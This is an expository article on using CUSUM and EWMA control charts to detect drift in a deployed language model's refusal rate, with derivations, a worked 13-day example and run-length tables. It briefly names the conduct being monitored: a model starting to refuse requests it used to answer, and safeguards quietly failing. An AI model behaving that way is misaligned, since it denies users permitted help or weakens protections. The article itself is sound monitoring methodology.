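# CUSUM and EWMA charts for detecting drift in deployed AI models, and the limits of zero-state run-length tests

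## Monitoring a deployed model's refusal rate: the basic terms

A control chart monitors a series of measurements and raises an alarm when their level appears to have shifted. Walter Shewhart set out the method in 1931, and factories still use it to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment. Two later designs combine evidence from successive measurements. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up signs of a shift. The exponentially weighted moving average chart (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts published in 1959, tracks an average that gives older measurements progressively less weight.

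Statisticians now propose the same tools for large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their behaviour can drift after release. One quantity to monitor is the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines. A rise may mean the model is declining requests it used to answer, and a fall may mean a safeguard has stopped working. Researchers usually compare charts by how fast they signal a shift that is already present when monitoring starts, but a deployed model may run for a year before anything changes.

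### What can change behind a fixed model name

Software developers choose a model by putting its name in requests to an API, the interface through which programs use the service. Some names are pointers that the provider can move to a new version of the model, as OpenAI's *Changelog* records for chat-latest on 7 October 2026. Other names refer to a fixed model, and Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay the same for the lifetime of a model ID. But Anthropic warns on the same page that updates to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

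Chatbot apps add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. The software developer Simon Willison keeps a public history of Anthropic's system prompts. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes that the company revised the prompt for its Haiku 4.5 model in January 2026, three months after the original, under the same version number. A system prompt can directly affect refusals, since it may list things the model must decline. Filters matter at least as much. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that retraining one classifier in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests its Fable 5 system diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

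A provider can also alter the system that runs the model while the service stays "healthy" by the usual measures of speed and uptime. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists inference engines, caching, routing, hardware and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) among the things that can change this way. Over more than four months of hourly checks, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counted 37 suspected changes across 29 of 189 monitored services.

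The users change too. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Winter holidays explain part of that shift, so some of it probably reversed. ChatGPT's shift was slower and longer, with a steady decline in work-related messages from July 2024 through December 2025, according to Axios's *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

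### Live traffic and fixed probes

Monitoring live traffic means sampling the responses that real users receive. The refusal rate in live traffic is the one that matters to users, but it can change either because the model changed or because the mix of requests did, since a model refuses some kinds of request more often than others. In the medical test of *HealMed* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 0.44% of questions across nine languages but 2.00% of those in Zulu. Swahili and Zulu together account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. A larger share of questions in Zulu would therefore raise the overall rate even if the model had not changed. Similarly, if a tenth of the traffic moves from requests that a model refuses 1% of the time to requests that it refuses 5.4% of the time, the overall rate rises by 0.44 percentage points.

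Alternatively, the operator can repeatedly send a fixed set of probe prompts. A change in the refusal rate then points to the model or its serving, because the requests have not changed. Leshin and colleagues do this with 800 short requests per check. However, the probes will miss a new filter on any topic they do not cover. They also have to be sent the same way as users' requests. Anthropic states in *System prompts* that its updates to the prompt for the apps do not apply to the API, so probes sent through the API would miss them. Something similar seems to have happened with xAI's Grok 4 in autumn 2025. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that responses to the same prompt on the website had an average score for validating pseudo-science of 33 and, two weeks later, 71, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8.

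*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends monitoring production figures continuously and also keeping a set of "canary" test cases. This is sensible because each method can catch changes that the other misses. If the refusal rate rises in live traffic but not on well-chosen canary cases, the first explanation to check is a change in what users are asking.

The operator has to decide what counts as a refusal. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API's "refusal" label marks an intervention by a separate classifier. The number of these labels can jump while the model's own answers stay the same, and an operator who counts only politely worded refusals in the text can miss the jump.

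### A rise from 2% to 2.44%

Suppose an operator samples 1,000 responses each day and marks each as a refusal or not. The day's responses form one batch, and the share of refusals is the monitored rate. In this example, its normal level is 2%, or 20 refusals a day. Real rates differ widely by model and task. On one set of coding requests, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) recorded refusal rates from 1.27% to 31.51%, counting empty answers as refusals.

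The daily figure will not be exactly 2% even if nothing changes. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs of 15 deployed models and made use of the fact that the same model, given near-identical prompts, sometimes refuses and sometimes does not. A refusal is in this sense partly a matter of chance. If every response has a 2% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily rate is

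√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0044,

which is 0.44 percentage points, or between four and five refusals. The level of 2% and the spread of 0.44 points make up the baseline, and the process is in control as long as the true rate stays at 2%.

The figure of 0.44 points assumes that responses are independent. Responses from a single conversation tend to have the same outcome, so a sample with many such clusters would vary by more than this. With fixed probes, the figure overstates the variation, because prompts that the model always or never refuses add nothing to the daily variation.

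If the true rate rises by one standard deviation, to 2.44%, and stays there, a service that answers a million requests a day will refuse about 4,400 more of them daily. The sample will average 24.4 refusals a day instead of 20, but about 15% of normal days have 25 or more, so one day's count cannot reveal the rise.

An ordinary significance test does not help much here. A test for a rise at the 5% level would raise an alarm at 28 refusals or more. That rule is reasonable for a single day picked in advance, but the operator applies it every day, with a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, prove that repeating a test at level α in every period gives a mean time to the first false alarm of at least 1/α, provided that the chance of a false alarm in each period is at most α whatever happened in earlier periods. If the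 tests are independent and exactly calibrated, the mean is exactly 1/α, here 20 days, and the chance of at least one false alarm within a month is nearly four in five. If the daily results may depend on one another in any way, the guaranteed minimum mean falls to (1 + 1/α)/2, here 10.5 days.

The operator can of course demand more evidence. With the limit three standard deviations above normal, at about 3.33%, and with the daily rate treated as normally distributed, a false alarm comes once in 741 days on average. But a day at the new level then crosses the limit with a probability of only 2.3%, so the rise goes undetected for 44 days on average. (Exact binomial counts, which are slightly skewed towards high values, shorten the two figures to roughly 400 and 28 days. The dilemma remains.)

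The rule is weak because it uses only one day's data at a time. A nine-day average has a standard deviation of about 0.15 points, so a rise of 0.44 points stands out clearly. But the operator does not know which nine days to average, because the start of the shift is unknown. CUSUM and EWMA charts are two ways to address this problem.

### The case for sequential alarms

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), the statistician Yao Xie argues that deployed language models need this kind of monitoring. Xie observes that good results before release may not last, because prompts and user populations shift, model updates alter behaviour, and hostile users turn up. The operator's main concern is then whether the system has entered a new regime, rather than whether a given answer is good. Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction for some property, estimating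 how that score behaves in a reference period, and raising an alarm when a running statistic crosses a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. The properties Xie lists include refusal behaviour and hallucination rates (how often a model makes things up). An alarm might lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

Xie's paper is a position paper, with no experiment and no comparison of charts. The task also looks harder there than in the example above, because Xie treats successive interactions as dependent on one another and expects that behaviour may keep changing after the initial change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) cites Xie and applies change detection within a single response, where the delay is the number of invented tokens (word fragments) that reach the user before the alarm. The choice of an alarm rule depends on how one measures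 its delay, whether over days or over tokens.

### Measuring false alarms and delay

The usual vocabulary is that of Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*. The change time, τ, is the position in the stream of the first observation after the shift. If the refusal rate is already 2.44% on the first day of monitoring, τ = 1; if it rises on day 400, τ = 400; if it never rises, τ = ∞. The run length, L, is the number of observations from the start of monitoring up to and including the alarm. (Xie's symbols are different: there τ is the time of the alarm and κ the time of the change.)

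The average run length, or ARL, is the expected value E(L). When τ = ∞, every alarm is false, and E(L) is the in-control ARL, the mean time to a false alarm. Designers normally set competing charts to the same in-control ARL before comparing how quickly they detect a change. Nguyen and Wang use the term k-ARL for the expected time until the k-th false alarm.

In a zero-state test, the shift is present from the first observation (τ = 1), when the chart is at its starting value. The result is again E(L), which here is the mean number of observations until the chart signals the shift.

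For later shifts there is the conditional expected delay, or CED:

D(τ) = E(L − τ + 1 | L ≥ τ).

D(τ) is the expected number of observations from the shift to the alarm, given that the chart raised no alarm before the shift. The "+ 1" counts the first shifted observation, so a rise on day 400 and an alarm on day 409 give a delay of 10 days. The condition L ≥ τ excludes runs that a false alarm ended before the shift. At τ = 1 it excludes nothing, so D(1) is the zero-state result.

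As the change time moves ever later, D(τ) normally approaches a fixed value, the steady-state delay:

lim D(τ) as τ → ∞.

This is the conditional version. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) traces the idea to work by Roberts in 1966. It also describes a cyclical version, in which the operator restarts the chart after each false alarm and keeps monitoring until the shift occurs. Roughly, according to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), the zero-state figure describes performance for early changes, and the conditional and cyclical figures describe performance for late ones.

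All of these are averages over what may have happened before the shift. The worst-case delay is stricter. It is the largest value of

E(L − τ + 1 | L ≥ τ, X₁, …, X_{τ−1})

over all change times τ and all earlier observations X₁, …, X_{τ−1} that raised no alarm. It covers the unlucky case in which the days just before the shift have left the chart as badly placed as possible.

These distinctions make no difference for the three-standard-deviation rule. It uses only the current day's data, so its expected delay is 44 days whether the rise comes on day 1 or day 400, regardless of earlier data. A chart with memory starts day 1 at a value its designer chose, but its state on day 400 depends on the previous 399 days of ordinary refusals. Knoth and colleagues consider it "often misleading" to look only at τ = 1, yet many comparisons of charts do just that, which leaves open whether a chart's speed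 on day 1 predicts its speed on day 400.

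## How a CUSUM chart detects a rise in the refusal rate

A CUSUM chart carries a single number from day to day, which measures how much better the recent data fit a raised refusal rate than the normal one. The chart raises an alarm when this number passes a threshold. Page's 1954 paper showed the chart's connection with the sequential probability ratio test, as Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues recount in *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*. In that test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, an analyst adds up the evidence from each observation for one hypothesis against another until the total is decisive either way. Monitoring is harder because the refusal rate starts out normal and may rise at an unknown time.

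### Scoring single responses

Suppose first that the operator looks at responses one at a time. The two hypotheses are a refusal rate of 2% and a refusal rate of 2.44%. A refusal is 0.0244/0.02 = 1.22 times as probable under the second as under the first. Any other response is 0.9756/0.98 ≈ 0.9955 times as probable, so it counts very slightly against a rise. These numbers are likelihood ratios. For independent responses they multiply, and their logarithms therefore add, which gives each response a score:

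refusal: ln(0.0244/0.02) ≈ +0.199

non-refusal: ln(0.9756/0.98) ≈ −0.0045

One refusal outweighs about 44 non-refusals. At the normal rate there are 49 non-refusals for every refusal, so the running total tends to fall. At 2.44% there are only 40, and it tends to rise. The expected change per response is

before the shift: 0.02 × 0.199 − 0.98 × 0.0045 ≈ −0.00043

after the shift: 0.0244 × 0.199 − 0.9756 × 0.0045 ≈ +0.00046

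or about −0.43 and +0.46 for a day of 1,000 responses. The opposite signs are no accident of this example. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, point out that the average score must be negative before the change and positive after it, provided the analyst has specified both distributions correctly.

The total tends to drift upwards only if the refusal rate is above about 2.21%. If the rate settles at 2.1%, the total still drifts downwards and an alarm may take a very long time. The operator's choice of 2.44% as the second hypothesis therefore also determines which smaller rises the chart will be slow to detect.

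### Why the sum never goes below zero

In a long deployment, a plain running total would detect a rise in the refusal rate too late to be useful. After 399 days without a rise, it would stand at about −173. If the rate then rose on day 400, the total would climb by 0.46 a day and take more than a year to get back to zero. The CUSUM method avoids this delay by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in radio signals, gives the same reason for the reset.

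The same rule follows from the likelihood ratio. If the operator knew the change time τ, the sensible total would include only the scores from τ onwards. Since τ is unknown, Wang and Xie take the largest total over all possible starting points. Write zᵢ for the score of response i. The statistic after t responses is

W_t = max over k of (z_k + z_{k+1} + … + z_t),

where k runs from 1 to t + 1 and the choice k = t + 1, an empty sum, counts as zero. When the next response arrives, every one of these candidate totals changes by the same amount, so the best candidate stays the best. Its only new rival is the empty sum. This gives the CUSUM recursion:

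W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t), with W₀ = 0.

The operator has to store only the latest value. The chart still accounts for every possible change time, because the recursion discards a starting point only once a later one will always give a larger sum.

Holding the sum at zero whenever it would go negative makes a false alarm certain eventually, though the designer can make false alarms rare. Without this reset, the sum would drift downwards while nothing has changed, and the probability of it ever reaching a height h above its starting point would be at most e^(−h), or about 0.7% for h = 5. With the reset, the sum has another chance to reach h each time it returns to zero.

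### The Bernoulli CUSUM

Statisticians call a yes-or-no observation a Bernoulli observation, and the chart just derived is the Bernoulli CUSUM. Reynolds and Stoumbos proposed it in 1999 for factories that inspect every item and class it as good or defective. They write it in a slightly different form. Dividing the scores by 0.199 + 0.0045 turns the recursion into

B = max(0, B + X − 0.0221),

where X is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. Mousavi and Reynolds set out the algebra in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. They also describe a convenient adjustment, which is to move the second hypothesis very slightly so that the constant becomes a simple fraction. Here a target of 2.46% instead of 2.44% makes it 1/45. After multiplying by 45, the operator adds 44 for each refusal, subtracts 1 for every other response, and stops at zero. The chart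 then has a finite number of possible values, and an analyst can compute its average run length exactly, with no need for simulation.

Saccucci and colleagues do this for a chart with a normal rate of 1% and a target of 2.5%. Their chart averages about 29,000 observations between false alarms. While the process is in control, the sum is zero roughly 40% of the time.

Reynolds and Stoumbos found that their chart detected changes substantially faster than the usual method of grouping items into samples and testing each sample alone, and that it also did better than a CUSUM of the grouped samples. An operator who sees responses as they arrive would benefit most when a change is large. If a faulty filter pushed the refusal rate to 20%, the sum would climb by about 0.036 per response and pass a threshold of 6 after roughly 170 responses, well before the end of the day's sample. A rise to 2.44%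 would take about ten days to detect either way, so grouping by day probably adds little delay.

### The daily chart

The daily version of the chart uses each day's batch of responses instead of individual responses. X is now the number of standard deviations by which the day's refusal rate is above the normal 2%. With 1,000 responses, the standard deviation is 4.43 refusals, so a day with 25 refusals has X = (25 − 20)/4.43 = 1.13. If the true refusal rate rises to 2.44%, the mean of X rises from 0 to 1.

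If X is approximately normal, the likelihood ratio for one day is exp(−(X − 1)²/2) divided by exp(−X²/2), and its logarithm simplifies to X − 0.5. For a shift of δ standard deviations the logarithm is δ(X − δ/2). The factor δ only changes the units, so the usual chart leaves it out:

C = max(0, C + X − k), with k = δ/2.

The chart starts at C = 0 and raises an alarm when C exceeds the threshold h. The reference value k is the amount by which a day must exceed normal before it counts as evidence of a rise. With k = 0.5, a day adds to the sum if it has 23 or more refusals and subtracts from it otherwise. The normal approximation puts this dividing line at 22.21 refusals a day. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the exact reference value for binomial counts, which here is 22.13, so the approximation has little effect.

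With k = 0.5 and δ = 1, C is itself a log-likelihood ratio. With a threshold of h = 5, the chart signals once the data since some starting point are about 148 times (e⁵) as probable under the raised rate as under the normal one.

Here is an invented run of 13 days in which the true rate rises to 2.44% on day 6.

| Day | Refusals | X | X − 0.5 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
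| 2 | 26 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 18 | −0.45 | −0.95 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 17 | −0.68 | −1.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.58 | 1.08 | 1.48 |
| 7 | 22 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 29 | 2.03 | 1.53 | 2.96 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.23 | −0.27 | 2.69 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 3.32 |
| 11 | 19 | −0.23 | −0.73 | 2.59 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.81 | 1.31 | 3.90 |
| 13 | 30 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 5.66 |

The first two days are a little high by chance and lift the sum to 1.04. Day 3 removes nearly all of that. Day 4 would take the sum to −1.09, so the chart resets it to zero. The counts are higher on average from day 6, but four of the eight days through day 13 have 25 refusals or fewer, and three of those four lower the sum. The alarm comes on day 13, when the sum passes the threshold of 5, after a delay of eight days. No day comes near the 34 refusals that the three-standard-deviation rule requires. Without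 the reset on day 4, the sum would have ended day 13 at 4.57, below the threshold.

### Dating the change

After the alarm on day 13, the operator will want to know when the refusal rate rose. The usual estimate is the first observation after the chart's last zero. In the table, the last zero is on day 4, so the estimate is day 5, one day too early.

We look at the last zero because it marks the current estimate of where the change began. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives this from the likelihood, showing that the most probable change time comes straight after the lowest point of the running total without resets. In the example, that total reaches its lowest value, −1.09, on day 4.

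The estimate can be too early if a few days with high refusal rates have, by chance, already lifted the sum when the shift arrives, as in this example, or too late if a few days with low rates return the sum to zero after the shift. A date that is off by a few days still narrows the search for a cause, because an operator can compare it with the dates of system prompt revisions, classifier updates and changes to the serving software.

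The same stretch of data also gives an estimate of the new rate. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives it as the baseline plus k + C/N, where N is the number of days since C was last zero. In the example, this is 0.5 + 5.66/9 ≈ 1.13 standard deviations above normal, or 25 refusals a day, which is the average of the counts from day 5 to day 13. The estimate tends to overstate a small shift somewhat, because an alarm is more likely to follow a run of unusually high days.

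Some charts use the last zero during monitoring. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) follows a method of Lorden and Pollak that continually re-estimates the size of the shift from the observations since the chart last reset to zero. This suits an analyst who cannot specify a target shift size in advance, but it makes the chart more complicated.

### How long until an alarm?

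The threshold h determines both how often false alarms occur and how long a real rise goes undetected. David Siegmund published a simple approximation for the two in 1985. In the form that *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses, it is

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²),

where Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166. The shift is the true displacement of the mean in standard deviations, and Δ is the average daily movement of the sum when it is away from zero. The formula treats the sum as a continuous path. A real daily sum moves in jumps, so it lands somewhat beyond the threshold when it crosses, and would land somewhat below zero if the chart allowed it. Adding 1.166 to h corrects for both.

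While nothing has changed, the shift is 0 and Δ = −0.5. With h = 5, b is 6.166 and

ARL ≈ (e^6.166 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 938 days.

After a rise to 2.44%, the shift is 1 and Δ = +0.5:

ARL ≈ (e^(−6.166) + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 10.3 days.

The approximation is good here. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* computes run lengths numerically for a pair of such charts, one for rises and one for falls. Its results imply about 931 days between false alarms for the upward chart alone. The corresponding detection delay is 10.4 days.

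These figures assume normally distributed data. Real refusal counts are skewed, which shortens the time between false alarms by a little over a quarter. That estimate comes from applying Siegmund's method to the binomial distribution, and simulating the chart would give a more precise figure.

The two results differ so much because the sum moves in different ways before and after the shift. After the rise, it climbs at half a unit a day, and the delay is roughly the height of the threshold divided by that speed. Before the rise, it can reach the threshold only through a run of high days that overcomes the downward drift, and such runs become exponentially rarer as the threshold goes up. Raising h therefore buys a great deal of protection from false alarms for a small additional delay:

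| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 2.44% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |
| 6 | 2,573 | 12.3 |

In this example, each extra unit of h adds two days of delay and multiplies the time between false alarms by nearly three, so doubling that time adds about 1.4 days of delay. In general, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the in-control ARL. Wang and Xie give this rule, which goes back to Gary Lorden's work in 1971.

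A CUSUM chart with h ≈ 4.77 gives false alarms as often as the single-day rule with its limit at three standard deviations, but it detects the rise in about 9.9 days instead of 44.

All these delays are zero-state results. Bourazas considers the difference from the steady-state figures small and "usually negligible in practice" for this chart.

### Choosing k for the shift that matters

The rule k = δ/2 comes from the likelihood ratio, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it gives the smallest possible worst-case delay for a shift of exactly δ. The operator still has to choose δ. Larger values of k suit larger shifts, as the comparison below shows at equal false-alarm rates. The thresholds come from a table in Bourazas's lectures and give about 1,000 days between false alarms. The delays, in days, come from Siegmund's formula.

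| k | h | Rise to 2.22% | Rise to 2.44% | Rise to 2.89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.585 | 31 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.071 | 39 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 2.665 | 83 | 14.7 | 3.3 |

The three rises are half, one and two standard deviations, and each chart is the fastest at detecting the rise it targets. Setting k too high delays detection more than setting it too low. A chart with k = 0.25 takes only about two days longer than the best chart to detect the largest rise, while a chart with k = 1 takes 52 days longer to detect the smallest. An operator who is unsure how large the shift will be and worries about slow deterioration therefore has some reason to set k low.

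When the shift equals k exactly, Δ is zero and the main formula cannot be used. *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) gives (h + 1.166)² for this case. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the result is 38 days for a rise to 2.22%, which matches the numerical result in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

Because k is measured in standard deviations, it also depends on batch size. With 4,000 sampled responses a day, the standard deviation of the daily rate falls to 0.22 percentage points. A rise to 2.44% is then a shift of two standard deviations, so the right reference value is k = 1, and the delay drops from 10.5 days to about 3.3. It therefore makes sense to start with the smallest rise that would matter to users, in percentage points, and work out δ from the number of responses the operator can check.

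The single-day rule detects very large jumps slightly faster than the CUSUM chart. It detects a rise of three standard deviations, to about 3.3%, in 2.0 days on average, while the CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes 2.6 days. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both charts together for this reason. Together they raise more false alarms than either chart alone, so the operator has to widen the limits a little.

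### A second sum for falls

The chart described so far can barely detect a fall in the refusal rate. If the rate drops by one standard deviation, to 1.56%, the upward sum drifts down faster than usual. By Siegmund's formula, the next alarm would then be more than 20 million days away.

The remedy is a second sum with the sign of X reversed:

C⁻ = max(0, C⁻ − X − k).

The lower sum, which detects a fall in the refusal rate, grows on days with unusually few refusals. In the 13-day example it rises to 0.18 on day 4, which had 17 refusals, and returns to zero on day 5. The operator runs both sums and acts on whichever passes h first.

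Two sums mean two sources of false alarms. Bourazas gives a rule from van Dobben de Bruyn (1968) for combining them:

1/ARL = 1/ARL⁺ + 1/ARL⁻,

where ARL⁺ and ARL⁻ belong to the separate sums. Two charts that each average 938 days between false alarms together average 469. To get back to 938, the operator can raise both thresholds to about 5.69, which lengthens the delay for a rise to 2.44% from 10.3 days to 11.7. If falls are more urgent than rises, nothing prevents the operator from giving the lower sum a lower threshold than the upper one.

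### When responses are not independent

The scores can be summed only because the derivation assumes that observations are independent. It also requires the normal mean and standard deviation to be known, as Lombard and Hawkins (2019) state in *CUSUM Average Run Length*.

Dependence between observations can make false alarms much more frequent. Mousavi and Reynolds examined a Bernoulli CUSUM with a normal rate of 1% and a target rate of 2.5%, letting each observation depend on the one before it. With no correlation, the chart averaged 29,249 observations between false alarms. A correlation of 0.05 reduced this to 18,465, and a correlation of 0.1 reduced it to 12,661. The overall defect rate was still 1%, but the defects arrived in clusters, and a cluster can raise the sum a long way before the defect-free observations that follow bring it down.

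Refusals within a conversation probably cluster in the same way, though sampling at most one response per conversation removes much of this clustering. Daily totals can also depend on one another, for instance when a news story prompts similar requests for a week. Bourazas reports that a daily-style CUSUM with a nominal average of 200 observations between false alarms actually averages 38 if successive values have a correlation of 0.5.

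A CUSUM chart can be adjusted for dependence between observations in two ways. Mousavi and Reynolds change the likelihood ratio so that each score takes the previous observation into account, and their chart detects changes more efficiently than an ordinary CUSUM with a raised threshold. Bourazas describes the more common approach of fitting a time-series model to normal data, subtracting its prediction from each new value, and running the standard chart on the differences. Either way, the operator needs a long stretch of normal data to estimate the dependence before monitoring begins.

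## How an EWMA chart detects the same rise

An EWMA chart raises an alarm when a running average of the refusal rate, weighted towards recent days, moves too far from its normal level. Roberts, who called it the "geometric moving average", used simulation to show that it is good at detecting small shifts. The operator has to choose how quickly the weight on older data decreases, but doesn't have to specify a second hypothesis such as 2.44%. The best choice of weighting again depends on the size of the shift.

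### A weighted average of past days

As before, X is the number of standard deviations by which a day's refusal rate is above the normal 2%. The average starts at Z₀ = 0, and after day i it becomes

Z_i = (1 − λ)Z_{i−1} + λX_i,

where λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With λ = 0.1, the new average is nine tenths of yesterday's average plus one tenth of today's X. If we replace Z_{i−1} by its own formula, then Z_{i−2}, and so on back to the start, we get

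Z_i = λX_i + λ(1 − λ)X_{i−1} + λ(1 − λ)²X_{i−2} + … + λ(1 − λ)^{i−1}X₁ + (1 − λ)^i Z₀.

With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each nine tenths of the one before. A day's weight therefore halves about every 6.6 days. The latest seven days carry 52% of the weight, and the latest 22 days carry 90%. The starting value still has a weight of 12% after 20 days, but practically none by day 400.

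The operator needs to store only yesterday's average. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez (2021), in *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts*, list this as one of the EWMA chart's advantages over the GWMA chart, which needs every past observation. The EWMA chart also never gives an older observation more weight than a newer one. Knoth and colleagues expect this of any sensible chart, but several newer designs don't do it.

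### Widening limits and fixed limits

The limits depend on how much Z varies while nothing has changed. If the days are independent and each X has variance 1, the variance of Z_i is the sum of the squared weights:

λ²[1 + (1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ + … + (1 − λ)^{2(i−1)}].

This is a geometric series. Its sum is λ²[1 − (1 − λ)^{2i}] divided by 1 − (1 − λ)², and the divisor equals λ(2 − λ), so

Var(Z_i) = [λ/(2 − λ)][1 − (1 − λ)^{2i}].

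The second bracket approaches 1 over time. With λ = 0.1, the long-run variance is 0.1/1.9 = 1/19, the same as for a plain average of 19 days, and the long-run standard deviation is 0.229. Limits set at 2.7 standard deviations are therefore ±0.62. The upper limit corresponds to an average of 22.7 refusals a day, or 2.27%. The lower limit detects falls, so one average can detect changes in both directions, whereas CUSUM needs two sums.

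Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, set the limits at 2.454 long-run standard deviations for an in-control ARL of 200 with λ = 0.1. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, set them at 2.814 for an in-control ARL of 500. Interpolating between the two gives an in-control ARL of about 370 days for a limit of 2.7. Half of those false alarms are for rises, so the chart falsely signals a rise about once in 740 days, almost exactly as often as the single-day rule with its limit at three standard deviations.

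Both papers fix the limits at their long-run value from the first day. Using the exact variance for each day instead gives limits that start narrow and widen. In the example, these limits are ±0.27 on day 1, ±0.50 on day 5, ±0.58 on day 10 and ±0.61 on day 20. According to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, the statistics package SAS draws widening limits by default.

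The choice between fixed and widening limits matters a good deal on day 1, when the average consists of a single X with a weight of 0.1. X has to exceed 6.2 to pass the fixed limit, which takes 48 refusals, but only 2.7 to pass the widening limit, which takes 32. The narrower limit is legitimate because the operator knows that Z started at exactly zero and has had little time to move by chance. By day 400 Z has had plenty of time to do so, the two kinds of limit coincide, and the narrow limits of the first week don't help detect a rise that begins then.

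Steiner (1999) observed in *EWMA Control Charts with Time-Varying Control Limits and Fast Initial Response* that widening limits in effect give the chart a head start, making it substantially more sensitive to early shifts, especially when λ is small. This fits the formula, which makes the long-run limit 3.2 times as wide as the day 1 limit when λ = 0.05, but only 1.5 times as wide when λ = 0.25.

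With fixed limits and an in-control ARL of 500, the shortest zero-state delay Lucas and Saccucci found for a one-standard-deviation shift is 10.2 observations, with λ between 0.12 and 0.15. Knoth, Woodall and Tercero-Gómez report 8.9 with widening limits, λ = 0.152 and the same in-control ARL. The two charts' limits are nearly identical in the long run (2.907 and 2.915 standard deviations), so practically all of the improvement comes from the first few weeks of monitoring. Anyone comparing zero-state results from different papers therefore has to check which limits each paper used.

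### The 13 days again

Here are the invented counts from the CUSUM example, in which the true rate rises to 2.44% on day 6, with λ = 0.1.

| Day | Refusals | X | Z | Widening limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 26 | 1.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 18 | −0.45 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 17 | −0.68 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
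| 8 | 29 | 2.03 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 19 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.81 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 13 | 30 | 2.26 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The EWMA chart raises an alarm on day 13 with either kind of limit, the same day as the CUSUM chart. With the widening limit, it nearly does so on day 12.

The average also estimates the current refusal rate. On day 13 it is 23.3 refusals a day, below the true 24.4 because it still includes days from before the rise. It is less useful for dating the change. The CUSUM chart's last zero, on day 4, is a clue to when the rise began, but Z is above the baseline on all 13 days and provides no similar clue.

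After the rise, the mean of X is 1. If Z is zero when the rise begins, its expected value after n days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This passes the limit of 0.62 after about 9.2 days, which is roughly how long the rise should take to show up. With widening limits and a rise on day 1, the expected value passes the limit after about 7.7 days.

These figures follow the expected path of Z and are not average run lengths. In a real run, random variation makes Z cross the limit earlier or later than the expected path does, and the average of these crossing times can differ from the time when the expected path crosses. The difference is modest here. With Lucas and Saccucci's limit of 2.814 standard deviations, the expected path crosses after 9.8 days, while the zero-state ARL is 10.3.

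### Inertia

On day 400 the average will probably not be at zero. Suppose a run of days with few refusals has lowered it to −0.5. Its expected value n days after the rise is then 1 − 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.62 after about 13 days, nearly four days later than if it had started from zero. These times again describe the expected path and are not ARLs. Statisticians call the delay caused by the low starting average the inertia problem. A CUSUM chart for rises has less of this problem because its sum cannot fall below zero.

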